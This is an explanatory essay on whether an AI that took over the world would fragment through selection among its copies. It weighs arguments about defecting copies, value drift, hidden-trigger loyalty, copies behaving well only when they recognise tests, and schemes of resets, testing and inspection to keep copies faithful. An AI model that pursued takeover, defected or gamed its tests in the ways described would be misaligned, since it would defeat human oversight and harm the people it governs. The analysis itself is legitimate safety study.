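# Would an AI singleton break up from within? The argument from selection among its copies

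## Singletons, copies and the argument from internal selection

A singleton is a world order in which one agency makes the decisions at the highest level and can stop any threat to its rule, from inside or outside. The philosopher Nick Bostrom took the word from set theory, where it means a set with a single member. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a sufficiently powerful artificial intelligence could be a singleton. The AI case causes the most worry because an AI might gain control of the world against the wishes of humans, which is called a takeover, and then keep it for good.

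Some writers argue that a lasting AI takeover is less likely than it looks. An AI that ruled the world would run as an enormous number of copies, they say, and copies change. On this view, changes that helped a copy multiply would spread, and in time the system would break up. Others reply that a capable AI could keep its copies faithful indefinitely.

### What the definition already contains

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) describes the agency at the top of a singleton as having both effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory, and "the ability to prevent any threats (internal or external)" to its existence and supremacy.

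Because the definition covers internal threats, an AI that its own parts can overthrow is not a singleton, and saying that singletons break up from within is close to a contradiction. The argument is about would-be singletons, meaning AIs that have beaten every outside rival. Its claim is that such an AI will either never acquire the power to prevent internal threats or will acquire it and later lose it. Bostrom leaves room for this possibility, writing that a singleton "might be perpetually stable" if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies develop far enough to prevent internal challenges.

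Taken literally, "any threats" is too strong a condition for any agent to meet. *Singletons and universal inevitable threats* (2018), a post on the blog Technically Exists, points out that no agency could survive the heat death of the universe, and concludes that singletons as Bostrom defines them probably cannot exist. This objection doesn't apply to a revolt of copies, which would be caused by agents. Under the post's definition, no agent can cause a universal inevitable threat, since an agent could always have acted otherwise. For the question about copies, it is enough to read Bostrom as meaning threats from other agents.

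His definition also allows for internal diversity. A singleton could contain a great variety of independent agents with goals of their own, as a liberal democracy does, and a superintelligent one might even run evolutionary algorithms to increase that variety. It breaks up when it divides into several independent powers, none of which can overrule the rest, so disagreement among copies, or between copies and the centre, is not enough.

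Bostrom argues that one advantage of a singleton is that it could steer evolution by changing which traits succeed in the population it governs. The argument from internal selection starts from the suspicion that an AI singleton is itself a population of copies subject to selection.

### Why one ruler would run as many copies

An AI ruler would have practical reasons to run as many copies, although the definition of a singleton doesn't require it. The most obvious reason is the amount of work. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman 2010) considers emulations, which are software models of individual human brains, and describes how one saved state could be copied billions of times to staff an army, a bureaucracy and a police force. There might be one such copy for each of the territory's other residents. An AI that didn't originate as a human brain could be copied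 in the same numbers.

The AI blogger Beren (2026) expects a ruling "supermind" to fill every niche with a specialised subagent. Each would have a narrow task and no power to set its own objectives or own resources. Many would be fragments of minds, which the system loads when it needs a particular skill. The narrator of the short story *One* is a ruling AI of roughly this kind, with a billion subagents. They all began as copies of one base model, and many have since been trained further for specialised work.

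Distance adds to the pressure because light takes hours to reach the outer planets, so a subagent there has to make some decisions on its own. Beren does not think this would be a problem for a singleton confined to the solar system, since empires in the age of sail held together despite delays of months. Across interstellar space, with one exchange of messages every million years, a distant part would have ample time to diverge from the rest.

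An AI that keeps improving will also build successors, changed versions meant to replace it. A successor differs from its predecessor by design, but whether its goals also differ is an open question.

Copies that start out identical can come to differ in more than one way, depending on what each one keeps. A language model's weights are the numbers, fixed in training, that determine how it responds to any input. If the weights stay frozen, copies differ only in their context, the text and data that a running copy has in front of it. Beren treats such copies as one individual running many times, because the same rule connects inputs to actions in all of them and the context disappears when the session ends. If a copy continues to learn while it works, its weights change and the rule changes with them, so two copies with different histories diverge. Saved notes and memories have a milder effect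 of the same kind, since they carry one session's experience into the next. Whatever a copy acquires after somebody starts it, including changes to its weights and saved notes, is its learned state.

A machine can duplicate a file almost perfectly, so most differences between copies would come from what each one learns and from deliberate redesign. The argument depends on fidelity, which is how closely a copy or successor matches the original in the relevant traits, above all its goals.

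It is less clear that there would be one original to match. *Deconfusing AI and evolution* describes a fully autonomous AI as a pool of code scattered over hardware parts that constantly wear out and get replaced, with no single place that holds all the code in the way that a cell holds a whole genome. That is one possible design, but an AI that worried about its own drift would have good reason to keep complete reference copies in several places.

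### When change counts as selection

Copies that change do not necessarily evolve. The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin set out what more it takes. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's theory to three conditions:

- Variation: individuals in the population differ.
- Unequal reproduction: the different types survive and multiply at different rates.
- Inheritance: offspring resemble their parents in how much they contribute to later generations.

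The listed conditions for selection include neither genes nor scarcity. Two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can eat still undergo selection if one divides faster, so spare hardware would not by itself exempt an AI. Which variant reproduces faster can depend on the environment. Lewontin reports test-tube experiments in which ordinary RNA and a mutant strain both doubled every minute. When the experimenters added a chemical that interferes with copying, the mutant took 2.0 minutes to double and the ordinary strain took 4.1. A change in a copy's goals might likewise give it no advantage under one set of rules and a large one under another.

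Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, refined the inheritance condition. The trait must be heritable, but reproductive success need not be. If tall individuals have more children in one generation and height is heritable, the next generation will be taller, even if tall individuals no longer have more children by then. Offspring only have to resemble their parents more than they resemble a random member of the population. A type can also spread by reproducing sooner, without having more offspring each time. In one of his cases, every individual splits in two, but type A does so daily and type B every second day. A then grows by a factor of 2 per day and B by $\sqrt{2}$, so from an equal start A outnumbers B by 32 to 1 after ten days.

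*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks 2023) applies these conditions to AI. Developers customise old systems, imitate successful ones and reuse their training data, so each generation resembles the last closely enough for selection, even without exact copying. The more useful or more persuasive systems then spread. However, Hendrycks is writing about rival companies and armies, and allows that unprecedented coordination could stop the process. A singleton is the most extreme form of coordination, so the internal version of the argument has to show that the three conditions also hold among the singleton's own copies.

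It is easy to see change and assume selection. Take 1,000 copies of one AI. In every round of work each copy hands over to exactly one descendant, which keeps whatever its parent learned. In every round, too, one copy in a hundred undergoes some change in its aims: one comes to prize tidy records over speed, another becomes excessively cautious. After ten rounds about 10% of the lineages have changed at least once, and after a hundred rounds 63% have. The ruler may be in serious trouble. But no variant has spread at the expense of another, and if the errors stopped, the mixture would stay exactly as it was. This is value drift on its own. (Biologists use "drift" for chance changes in how common a type is. Value drift means any change in what a system aims at, whether or not the change helps it to multiply.)

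Now stop the errors, and suppose that ten of the 1,000 copies share one particular change. They divert a little of the computing time they manage into running more copies of themselves, and so leave 10% more descendants per round than the others do. These are defectors: they turn the system's resources to their own continuation. Chance aside, the ratio of defectors $D$ to faithful copies $F$ after $t$ rounds is

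$$\frac{D_t}{F_t} = \frac{10}{990} \times 1.1^{t}$$

Defectors become the majority in round 49 and make up more than 99% of the population by round 100. This growth is internal selection, and it requires no errors after the first ten.

The spread of defection also depends on inheritance. If every new copy starts from the saved original instead of from its parent, the defectors still leave more descendants, but the descendants are faithful, and defection is gone after one round. Shulman's proposal for emulations works this way, deleting each copy after a short period of work and starting a fresh one from the same saved state.

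In Beren's formula for the outcome of selection, the share of a variant $\pi$ is proportional to $e^{\beta S(\pi)}$, where $S$ measures how well the variant does under selection and $\beta$ is the strength of selection. Two variants with the same $S$ keep equal shares however large $\beta$ becomes. If their $S$ differs by 1, then at $\beta = 5$ the better one is about 150 times as common. Selection therefore gives a reason to expect that altered copies will be good at seizing resources, whereas drift does not, because it can move copies in any direction, including many that make no difference to $S$.

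### The argument in steps

Participants in online debates about AI have put the argument in several forms. Its skeleton is this:

1. An AI that rules the world will run as very many copies, subagents and successors.
2. Fidelity will be imperfect, so some of them will come to have different goals and will pass the difference on.
3. Some of these variants will gain by defecting: the system will copy them, or keep them running, more often than the rest.
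4. Policing, the work of finding defectors and removing them or denying them the means to multiply, will fail in the end.
5. So the singleton will not last.
6. So takeover by a singleton is less likely.

The second premise requires copying to be inaccurate enough for the ruler's goals to change in some copies, yet accurate enough for a defector's goals to persist in its descendants. This is possible, for instance if copies learn on the job and pass their learned state on to their descendants, but "copies are never perfect" does not establish it.

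Lewontin's conditions cover the first three premises but not the fourth. Defectors could arise every day and the system could still catch them, as a healthy body destroys most would-be tumours. Beren expects a supermind to need very strong alignment of its subagents to prevent what he calls "AI cancer". The economist Robin Hanson, replying to Shulman in *Shulman On Superorgs* on the blog Overcoming Bias, warns that parts of a large system that adapt to local circumstances may change their values as they do so, and that detecting and eliminating the differences might take a lot of resources. This doesn't imply that the system would be unable to do it.

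The words "in the end" also need support, because a singleton that could fail in any given year will not necessarily fail eventually. With a constant 1% risk per year, it has a 37% chance of lasting a century and about a 0.004% chance of lasting a thousand years. But if the ruler gets better at policing and the risk halves every year, from 1% to 0.5% to 0.25% and so on, the yearly risks add up to only 2%, and the chance of lasting forever is about 98%. The fourth premise therefore needs an argument that the risk does not fall, or falls only slowly.

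Even if policing does fail, the fifth step is ambiguous, because the original AI could lose control in two ways. Several kinds of defector might divide the system among themselves, which would be a breakup. Or a single lineage of defectors might spread through the whole system, which would replace the original AI with a singleton that has different goals.

The sixth step moves from how long a takeover would last to how likely it is. An empire that falls after a century still conquered its territory. If the risk of collapse is a constant 1% per year, the average reign is a hundred years, whether the chance of takeover was one in a hundred or nine in ten. The argument needs another premise to connect duration to probability. The AI might foresee its own breakup and decide not to attempt a takeover, or the breakup might come early enough to stop a takeover already under way. Alternatively, "takeover"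 might have meant "lasting takeover" all along, in which case the conclusion follows but doesn't limit the chance of a short one.

People who say that a singleton would be unstable may be making a weak claim or a much stronger one. The weakest is that defectors will appear, which is nearly certain if there are enough copies. If one copy in a million goes wrong, a billion copies will include about a thousand defectors. Bostrom could accept this, because his singleton has to prevent threats, and a thousand scattered defectors may not be a threat. A stronger claim is that defectors will end the singleton, and this needs the fourth premise in full. The strongest is that no singleton can form at all. For that, defectors would have to win during the takeover, when the AI has been through fewer generations of copying and selection has had less time to work. However, the AI's security may also be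 weaker then, and defectors could find allies outside.

Other arguments also conclude that no singleton will form, but they don't support the argument from internal selection. Beren (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, considers a singleton unlikely because rival AIs would probably develop close together and form coalitions against any leader. But the same essay suggests that AIs might be mostly free of the internal misalignment and cascading defection that limit the growth of human organisations.

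## The case that a singleton would break up from within

Writers who expect an AI singleton to break up think it would have some form of the internal conflicts found in large human organisations, but their claims vary widely in strength. Hanson argues only that shared values are unlikely to unite an organisation the size of a civilisation. One participant in online debates about AI thinks there is at least a 30% chance that competition will shape the values of powerful AIs indefinitely. Wolf Tivy, an editor at the magazine Palladium, argues that a singleton is impossible.

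### Keeping values the same across a large system

Hanson was writing about brain emulations, which Shulman had suggested could form "superorganisms", groups whose members would sacrifice themselves for shared aims. Hanson reads Shulman as assuming that a mind's values fit in a small, fixed file. Storing such a file takes almost no resources, and giving every part of a system the same file should take no more than giving each part a different one.

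In his reply on Overcoming Bias, Hanson doubts that values can be separated so neatly from the rest of a mind. If what a mind wants is mixed up with what it knows and how it thinks, the ruler has no separate file of values to check against the original. He also notes that values are more uniform within one animal's brain than across its family or species, and within a team or firm than across a nation. Large groups have not become as uniform as small ones, even though coordination brings huge gains in war.

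The pattern is weaker evidence about AI than about people, because a nation's citizens, unlike an AI's copies, did not start out identical. Beren also reads the history differently. He argues that by the 17th and 18th centuries European states could run huge empires with few revolts or civil wars, and that coalitions of rivals were the main obstacle to further expansion. If he is right, the size at which internal conflict becomes crippling depends on how well a ruler can administer its territory, and an AI might do that far better than any European state did.

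Hanson adds that agents with identical values can still coordinate badly. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) gives a small example. Somebody asks an AI to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second round and asks again. The AI gets \$10 if it chose green both times, \$5 if it chose red both times and nothing otherwise. Under one decision rule, which picks the best action for each situation separately, the AI will press red if it thinks the probability that its other self pressed red is above two thirds. If both selves press red, they get half of what they could have had. Failures of this kind make a system wasteful but don't produce defectors, since both selves still want the same money.

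Hanson objects that Shulman's remedy for changing values, regularly resetting working copies, would greatly reduce innovation. Copies that have adapted to different tasks may be impossible to merge into one mind with all their skills, so the ruler would have to rely on an all-rounder that is worse at each task than the best specialist. Suppose a specialist produces 10 units an hour at its own job and the all-rounder produces 7 at any job. A ruler that uses only the all-rounder gives up 30% of its output. That would ruin a firm in a competitive market, but a singleton has no competitors and could bear the loss indefinitely. The loss matters more during a takeover, when rivals still exist.

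Hanson also partly concedes this point. He expects that in a labour market of emulations, all the workers in one range of tasks would be copies of a single, intensely trained emulation, which would make it easier for them to agree on values. An AI ruler could likewise copy all its workers in each trade from one tested original.

He concludes that emulations' organisations might be only "somewhat larger" than ours, because property rights, contracts and trade would provide most of the gains from coordination with little effort, and emulations would therefore have little reason to build deep loyalty. He is predicting how large organisations would grow in a world that has many of them. He does not argue that an organisation that already ruled the world would break up.

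### The principal-agent problem and cancer

In an early version of the case, from a forum discussion, its proponent was 90% confident that a singleton AI is unstable and therefore highly unlikely to dominate the future, because it could not escape the principal-agent problem from economics. This problem arises when somebody (the principal) delegates work to somebody else (the agent) who has different aims and knows things the principal doesn't. If a singleton controls its distant subagents tightly, they will do their jobs less well, as military units do when they must wait for orders, but if it gives them freedom, they may act against its goals.

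Another participant objected that ant colonies mostly avoid the problem, and argued that humans suffer from it because evolution made each of them selfish, whereas nobody would have to make an AI's subagents selfish. The proponent gave cancer as a counterexample. The cells of a body descend from a single cell and have almost the same genes, yet some still multiply in ways that harm the body. A body is a better comparison for an AI than a human organisation is, because its parts begin as near-copies with no prior conflict.

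The objector pointed out that software copies itself far more accurately than a cell does, but a subagent that faces unexpected conditions still has to change after copying. The two sides then discussed a safe subagent, which would keep its instructions in read-only memory, regularly wipe everything else and destroy itself if its backup instructions failed. The proponent thought that a singleton that built only such subagents would give up all adaptability. The objector replied that the singleton might accept this if losing control would be worse. By the end they were arguing over whether stability was worth the loss of adaptability, which falls far short of showing that stability is impossible.

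*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) applies the same diagnosis to existing systems in which one AI hands tasks to others. A subagent that knows something its principal cannot observe may do best by withholding or distorting it, and one that wants more resources may deliberately underperform to get them. Both require the subagent to have an objective of its own. Hidden information alone would not make it cheat, so the principal-agent problem does not explain where the first defectors come from. An AI ruler could also use the paper's proposed remedy, mechanism design, which means setting the rules so that agents do best for themselves by acting as the principal wants.

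### When careless copying pays

The participant who gives the 30% figure starts from how much effort it takes to build faithful successors. The central idea is the autopoietic agent, whose actions increase, in expectation, the number and influence of beings similar to itself. The definition doesn't depend on motives, so an AI that wanted only paperclips would qualify if it spread successfully.

People who think that competition will stop shaping values usually argue that a sophisticated agent can compete as hard as it needs to now and use what it gains for its real aims later. This works only if its future self and its successors still have those aims, and making sure of that takes time and effort. An agent that would accept almost any successor can skip that work and expand faster.

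A toy calculation shows how large the effect could be. Suppose each agent builds two successors and then retires. Careful agents take a month and a half per generation, and all their successors share their values. Careless agents take one month, and 90% of their successors share their values. After a year, one careful founder has 256 descendants. A careless founder has 4,096, of which about 1,157 still have its values if changed lineages never change back. That is more than four times the careful founder's total. If only 70% of careless successors kept their parent's values, about 57 descendants would still have the founder's values, fewer than the careful founder's 256. So competition can favour imperfect fidelity without favouring no fidelity at all, as the participant concludes.

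But even in the favourable case, 72% of the careless founder's descendants no longer share its values. An agent racing others for territory might accept this because it would otherwise end up with less territory. A singleton that wants to stay in charge has no such reason to fill its domain with agents that disagree with it, and it can decide how many successors each part may build.

The participant expects some competition among a singleton's parts anyway, and warns that a singleton that suppressed it completely would risk decaying and eventually being destroyed. The same pressure could operate inside a mind, where a process that gains influence through bold moves may come to dominate more cautious ones. In a more speculative appendix, the participant suggests that carelessness is most advantageous near unclaimed resources, such as an empty solar system or a new type of processor. Where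 resources are fixed, the average agent can do no more than replace itself. If so, a singleton would face most of the danger at the edges of its territory, where the centre is also slowest to intervene.

The 30% is a lower bound on the chance that competition continues with at least some strength, in a future that may contain many independent AIs. It isn't an estimate of the chance that a singleton would break up.

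### Rot, and the missing enemy

In *Will World Government Rot?*, Hanson gives a fuller basis for the warning about rot. He observes that large software systems decay as programmers adapt them to new hardware and customers. Parts that used to be separate come to depend on one another, each further change takes more work, and eventually somebody rewrites the system from scratch. Legal codes grow tangled in a similar way, though a ruler can sometimes simplify them, as the emperor Justinian did with Roman law. Hanson also notes that industries with very few firms innovate less and that empires fall.

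Hanson makes a related point about AI in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of a book by the philosopher Will MacAskill. MacAskill argues that an AI able to copy itself onto new hardware could keep the same values in force for as long as civilisation lasts. Hanson replies that immortality does not make values stable. Cities and nations can outlive all their members, yet their values still change, and software needs constant changes even though its files never age.

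Yet a program that nobody edits stays the same, and it becomes useless only because the world around it changes. Software rot therefore threatens a singleton that has to keep adapting, but one that has already remade the world the way it wants may have less adapting to do.

The evidence on whether age makes collapse more likely is mixed. *Will World Government Rot?* cites research in which firms' death rate does not seem to depend on age, although older firms grow more slowly. Hanson later added a study of premodern states, which became more fragile as they aged. Either pattern would be enough for the premise that policing eventually fails, because the risk does not fall with age in either case. But both studies cover organizations that had rivals, which a singleton would not have.

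Tivy thinks the lack of rivals makes matters worse. In *God Hates Singletons* (Palladium, 2023), he argues that minds and states are unified only while they act together against outside resistance. A ruler of the whole world would have no credible external enemy, so its factions would have nothing to unite against and would seek power over one another. Hanson makes a milder version of this point about world government. He writes that as outside competition weakens, politics can focus more on internal conflict and on rent seeking, which means fighting over existing wealth instead of creating more.

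In the same passage, Hanson says that governments without rivals are also freer to suppress dissent and entrench themselves, which counts against a breakup. A faction that rebels against a world ruler has no foreign power to supply it with weapons or shelter. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how capable the ruler is, and Hanson's later *Beware Competent World Govt* supports this. He expects a world government of any existing type to be short-lived. But he worries about one run by futarchy, his proposal that people choose the goals and betting markets choose the policies. If its goal were to preserve itself, it might be quite effective at preventing rivals from arising.

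*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* disputes the idea that a superintelligence would keep a trivial goal for ever. It argues that even after its last rival had gone, a singleton would have to repair itself, police its descendants and prepare for threats that it cannot fully model, so it would still face pressure to become more intelligent. The essay concedes that its view is much less comforting if a singleton locks in its goal before such pressures can act. Even without such a lock-in, the pressure need not divide the singleton, which might respond by becoming more intelligent and changing its goals while staying in sole control.

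### Factions and outdated values

Tivy gives two more reasons to expect division. The first is that a ruler cannot settle every question of strategy by thinking. He imagines a superintelligence unsure whether to base its economy on something like heavy industry or on self-replicating nanotechnology. To find out, it has to build both on a large scale, and the two then compete for space and resources. The second reason is specialisation. He argues that intelligence agencies, military branches and profit-driven industries have conflicting practical incentives even when they agree on ultimate values.

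In human governments this is plainly true, partly because people's careers depend on the survival of their agency. A copy that cared only about the ruler's goals would lose nothing it valued if the ruler shut its project down. So Tivy needs to explain how subagents come to care about their own projects, and selection could be the explanation. If the ruler gives more computing power to the projects whose subagents argue for them most persuasively, and staffs the expanded projects with copies of those subagents, then subagents that argue for their own projects will multiply, even if nobody intended it. Without such a process, the conflict is political, and the ruler can settle it by making a decision.

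His other reason is that values lose their meaning as the world changes. He writes that liberty was a fairly clear idea in 18th-century America, but its success has since made it ambiguous and sometimes harmful. An AI instructed to protect people might have to decide what counts as a person after technology had produced minds nobody foresaw.

This is value drift. If every copy reinterprets the goal in the same way, the singleton stays united but has different aims. It divides only if the copies reach different interpretations and the centre cannot impose one. Tivy thinks the centre would fail because either the system would adapt to evade a central dictator, or the dictator would absorb so many of the conflicts that its own mind became incoherent. The first possibility is a case of selection if the parts that evade control survive and spread. The second depends on how much disagreement one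 mind can contain. Tivy supports it with an analogy to human minds and states, but gives no mechanism specific to AI.

In his account, selection also acts later, when war among the factions would destroy any values that did not help them survive, but by then the breakup has already begun.

Tivy requires a singleton to be more unified than Bostrom does, whose definition allows independent agents inside it. Tivy goes further than anyone else in denying that a singleton could last, but he still expects artificial general intelligence to cause human extinction if it works.

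### What follows from Gödel and Löb

The rest of Tivy's case is mathematical. He lists limits on self-reference, including Gödel's incompleteness theorems, Löb's theorem and the halting problem, and finds it "suggestive" that the obstacles to stable agency are mathematically fundamental. He adds that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Eliezer Yudkowsky led a long search for AI designs with provably stable goals, failed to find one.

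Löb's theorem bears most directly on successors. Imagine an AI that acts only when it can prove, in a formal system $T$, that the action is safe. It considers building a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same system. It cannot list in advance everything that the successor will prove, so it wants a general guarantee that whatever $T$ proves is true. Writing $\Box P$ for "$T$ proves $P$", it wants to prove $\Box P \rightarrow P$ for every statement $P$. But Löb's theorem is that

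$$\text{if } T \vdash (\Box P \rightarrow P), \text{ then } T \vdash P.$$

An AI with the general guarantee could therefore prove every statement, including $0 = 1$ and "this bomb is safe to touch". If $T$ is consistent, the AI cannot have this guarantee.

The AI could give its successor a weaker system, which $T$ might be able to prove sound, but then each generation can prove less than the last. If there are ten systems, and each can prove the soundness only of those weaker than itself, the line ends after nine successors. Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle.

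Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described the obstacle in 2013 in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* and showed that technical methods can avoid it. An agent "tiles" if it approves the construction of agents much like itself, with similar goals, as a tile repeats across a floor. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes two of their constructions. Each yields an endless sequence of agents in which every agent can provably justify activating the next, and none falls below a fixed level of deductive power. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents reason about themselves, then offers two further logics that avoid the obstacle. So even an AI that requires proof can sometimes avoid the obstacle.

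Most AIs would not insist on proof. Demski and colleagues, crediting Stuart Armstrong, note that the theorem does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. An AI can be 99.9999% confident in a successor without proving anything about it. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues that even a proof about the outside world rests on assumed probabilities and is no more reliable than a statistical calculation. If so, an AI loses less certainty than it seems to by giving up proof.

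There are still few positive results for agents of this kind. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it Vingean reflection when an agent trusts its future self to pursue its goals without being able to predict what that self will do. It notes that results at the time covered only limited decision procedures, such as those that settle for a good enough outcome. Demski and colleagues prove a simple theorem for an agent that chooses its entire policy at once. If outcomes depend only on how the agent behaves and not on how it thinks, the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, because some policy without self-modification produces the same behaviour and is just as good. They find this unsatisfying because no realistic agent can plan every response in advance. For an agent that decides case by case, their first proof has to assume that there are no coordination traps like the one with the buttons.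 They accept that such theorems are far from giving practical advice.

Even a complete theory of tiling would answer only part of the question. It would establish that an AI doesn't want to change its goals, but a copy's goals can also change by accident or through what it learns while working.

These theorems don't imply instability for a simpler reason, which is that a successor can be trustworthy even if an AI cannot prove it. The halting problem shows that no single method can decide, for every possible program, whether it will stop. Programmers can still prove that particular programs stop, and they can choose to write programs for which the proof is easy. A singleton could likewise choose successors that are easier to verify. If limits on self-proof were enough to break up a singleton, they would also break up each faction that left it. MIRI's failure to find a design is weak evidence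 too, because a research programme can miss a design that exists.

Gödel's and Löb's theorems give some reason to doubt that a ruler could ever reduce the risk to zero. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) settles for approximate trust in successors over a limited period, and concludes that the formal limits constrain self-improvement without ruling it out. Approximate trust may become inadequate over a long enough reign, because even a tiny risk at each succession adds up unless it keeps falling. Whether the ruler could make it fall fast enough, and whether a bad successor could spread, depend on engineering and policing and can't be settled by the theorems.

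## The case that a capable AI could keep its copies faithful

The main reply to the argument from internal selection is that an AI ruler could control what its copies inherit. Shulman described a basic method for brain emulations, and he and two co-authors later worked out a fuller version for newly designed AI. In the discussion thread *Robin Hanson on Carl Shulman's recent paper*, Shulman says that emulations will probably not come first, but that some points in his emulation paper also apply to other kinds of AI.

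### Save, test, run, delete

In Shulman's proposal, an operator saves an emulation's complete state, including its motives and loyalties, so that every copy starts with them. The operator then runs test copies to learn what those loyalties are, using exhaustive psychological tests, staged situations and direct observation of the software. If the results are good, the operator starts as many working copies as there are jobs, lets each run for a short time, then deletes it and starts a fresh one from the same file. Experience can still change a copy's values, but each copy has little time to change, and deleting it prevents other copies from inheriting the change.

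Some jobs take longer than a copy is allowed to run. For these, Shulman would let a copy learn what the job requires, save a new snapshot of it, and use that snapshot to start copies that each do a short piece of the work. But the snapshot would also keep any change in values that came with the learning, so the operator would have to test each new snapshot as carefully as the original.

Improving the copies carries a similar risk. Shulman imagines trying different kinds of education on thousands or millions of copies, making the best performers the template for the next generation and deleting the rest. This is selective breeding, and if the operator scored only productivity, a copy that had become both more productive and more selfish could become the template for the whole next generation.

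Resets also cannot remove a flaw already in the saved state. Suppose the original is loyal except when it sees a certain rare signal. Every fresh copy will have the same disposition, so one signal could make them all disloyal at once. The ruler would then lose control, though not through internal selection, since no variant would have to spread.

Emulations of people might object to being deleted. Shulman thinks some would accept it because they care more about a cause than about themselves, as a soldier might, and others because they would regard a copy made the night before as the same person. He cites a survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third leaned towards saying the person survives, and slightly fewer towards saying the person dies. An AI not modelled on a human might have no wish to survive.

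Even perfect copies can become rivals, however, if their goal refers to whoever holds it. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, imagines an AI that gets credit only for the paper clips it makes itself. If it builds a second AI with a copy of this goal, the second AI will want credit for its own paper clips and compete with the first for steel. An AI that wanted the world to contain as many paper clips as possible, whoever made them, would not create this rivalry. Shulman points out that even a somewhat selfish mind has a reason to prevent such rivalry. If A makes two copies, B and C, and cares about both equally, A will usually get more of what it wants if B and C also care about each other equally.

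### Competition between groups

Shulman expects competition to favour superorganisms, because their members accept deletion. If anyone can copy a skilled emulation, its owners will make more copies until wages fall to the cost of the hardware. Suppose that cost is \$1 an hour, and that a group gets 20% more work from the same hardware because it always runs copies that are fresh and at their best. The group can pay up to \$1.20 an hour for the hardware. If it bids the price up to that level, emulations that insist on living longer still earn \$1 and can no longer pay to run. Shulman thinks the real advantage could be severalfold for tasks that take less than an hour.

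A superorganism could also restrain its own growth. If it trained an unusually productive worker and that worker copied itself without limit, wages would collapse and the group would earn little from its investment. Members with shared, stable values could limit their copying without legal enforcement. Because defectors would keep copying themselves, a group that benefits from restraint has an immediate reason to keep them out.

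War would add to the pressure. Shulman describes two powers, either of which could destroy the other by striking first, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's own inhabitants. Self-concerned individuals would therefore each face a 90% chance of death if their side struck first. Members of a superorganism would see these losses as no worse than an ordinary day of deletions, because the group could replace them once it had built new hardware.

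This explains how loyal groups might come to dominate, but not how the winning group would stay loyal. While groups compete, a group that lets selfish copies multiply is at a disadvantage. Once no other groups are left, that pressure ends, and the ruling AI depends entirely on its tests and resets. This is less worrying for an AI than for Tivy's human factions, because a saved file can stay the same without outside competition.

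Shulman also describes how several superorganisms could form a singleton without a war. Two states that distrust each other might want to ban a dangerous technology, but neither wants the other's inspectors to learn its secrets. He proposes joint teams of copies from every lineage in the coalition. The teams run inside an open-source program that protects them from tampering. All members examine the same sensor feeds, and each can raise the alarm independently. Messages to the outside are short and public, which makes it hard to hide a coded message in them, and regular resets erase whatever secrets the team has seen. If enough superorganisms joined, the system could govern the world.

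A singleton of this kind would contain lineages with different aims from the start, so it could split along those lines. It would rely more on the lineages inspecting each other than on shared values. A singleton with only one lineage could likewise train some of its inspectors separately, so that a flaw in the main lineage would be less likely to affect all of them.

### Keeping the original in charge

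Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-In*, apply similar methods to whole institutions. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They argue that people could use AGI to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. Lock-in means that a set of goals or institutions stays in force for a very long time.

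Error-correcting codes and widely scattered backups would protect the file that stores the goal. Applying the goal to a world that its makers did not foresee is harder than storing it. Tivy raised this worry about liberty, a word whose meaning became less clear as the world changed. Finnveden and colleagues would store an entire mind instead of a text. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a technology they never imagined, but an institution could restart a saved AI and ask it.

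MacAskill uses the same idea in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. He imagines a world power that trains an AGI to understand and enforce a constitution, stores copies of its weights in several places, and gives it control of the army and police or ensures they obey it. As the working AGIs learn and change, the power reloads the original to check that they still have the same goals. He compares this to conjuring the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the American constitution.

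The restarted original would know nothing of what had happened since it was saved, so others would have to brief it, and a slanted briefing could bias its verdict. Finnveden and colleagues therefore suggest restarting several copies, briefing them in different ways, letting some advise on how to brief the others, and having them discuss the decision. This is too slow for everyday work, so ordinary AIs would try to do whatever the slower process would have recommended, after thorough testing on the most common situations in their jobs. The institution would reset them frequently where their jobs allowed.

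Some jobs need months or years of accumulated knowledge, which resetting the worker would destroy. For these jobs, the institution could use supervisors that had spent much less time on the problem. They might not be able to tell whether each decision was the best one, but they could block anything catastrophic, retest the worker's motives, and use software tools to read its internal computations.

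Finnveden and colleagues suggest guarding against chance changes in values with a majority vote among AIs with slightly different histories. If each of five voters has an independent 1% chance of having gone wrong, the chance that three or more have gone wrong, and so can outvote the rest, is about 1 in 100,000. But a vote gives almost no protection against changes with a common cause. If the same persuasive argument has changed all five voters' minds, they will vote unanimously for the wrong answer.

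A copy could also behave well in a test only because it had recognised the test. Finnveden and colleagues reply that testers at least as capable as the copy would notice anything that gave the test away, and could remove it. They concede that some situations are easy to recognise but hard to stage. For example, a copy might behave well until it saw the two prime factors of a particular, very large number. The copy could check the factors with one multiplication, but testers who did not know them could not stage the situation. The institution would then have to supervise the copy whenever something unprecedented happened, or find the hidden plan by examining the copy's internal computations.

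If none of this worked, the institution could keep its AIs away from information that made them behave badly, though their decisions would be worse as a result. In the extreme, it could stop research in philosophy, or halt technological and social change altogether. If nothing changed, the copies would have little to learn, so they would have few occasions to drift.

An institution that stagnated completely before developing space travel would die when the Sun makes the Earth uninhabitable, in a billion years or two. One that spread to distant stars would lose contact with its outposts. Finnveden and colleagues think that each outpost could still keep the original values, and that all of them could carry the same rules for settling any differences if they met again. The outposts would be independent in practice, but their aims would not conflict, which is a much milder division than Beren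 expects.

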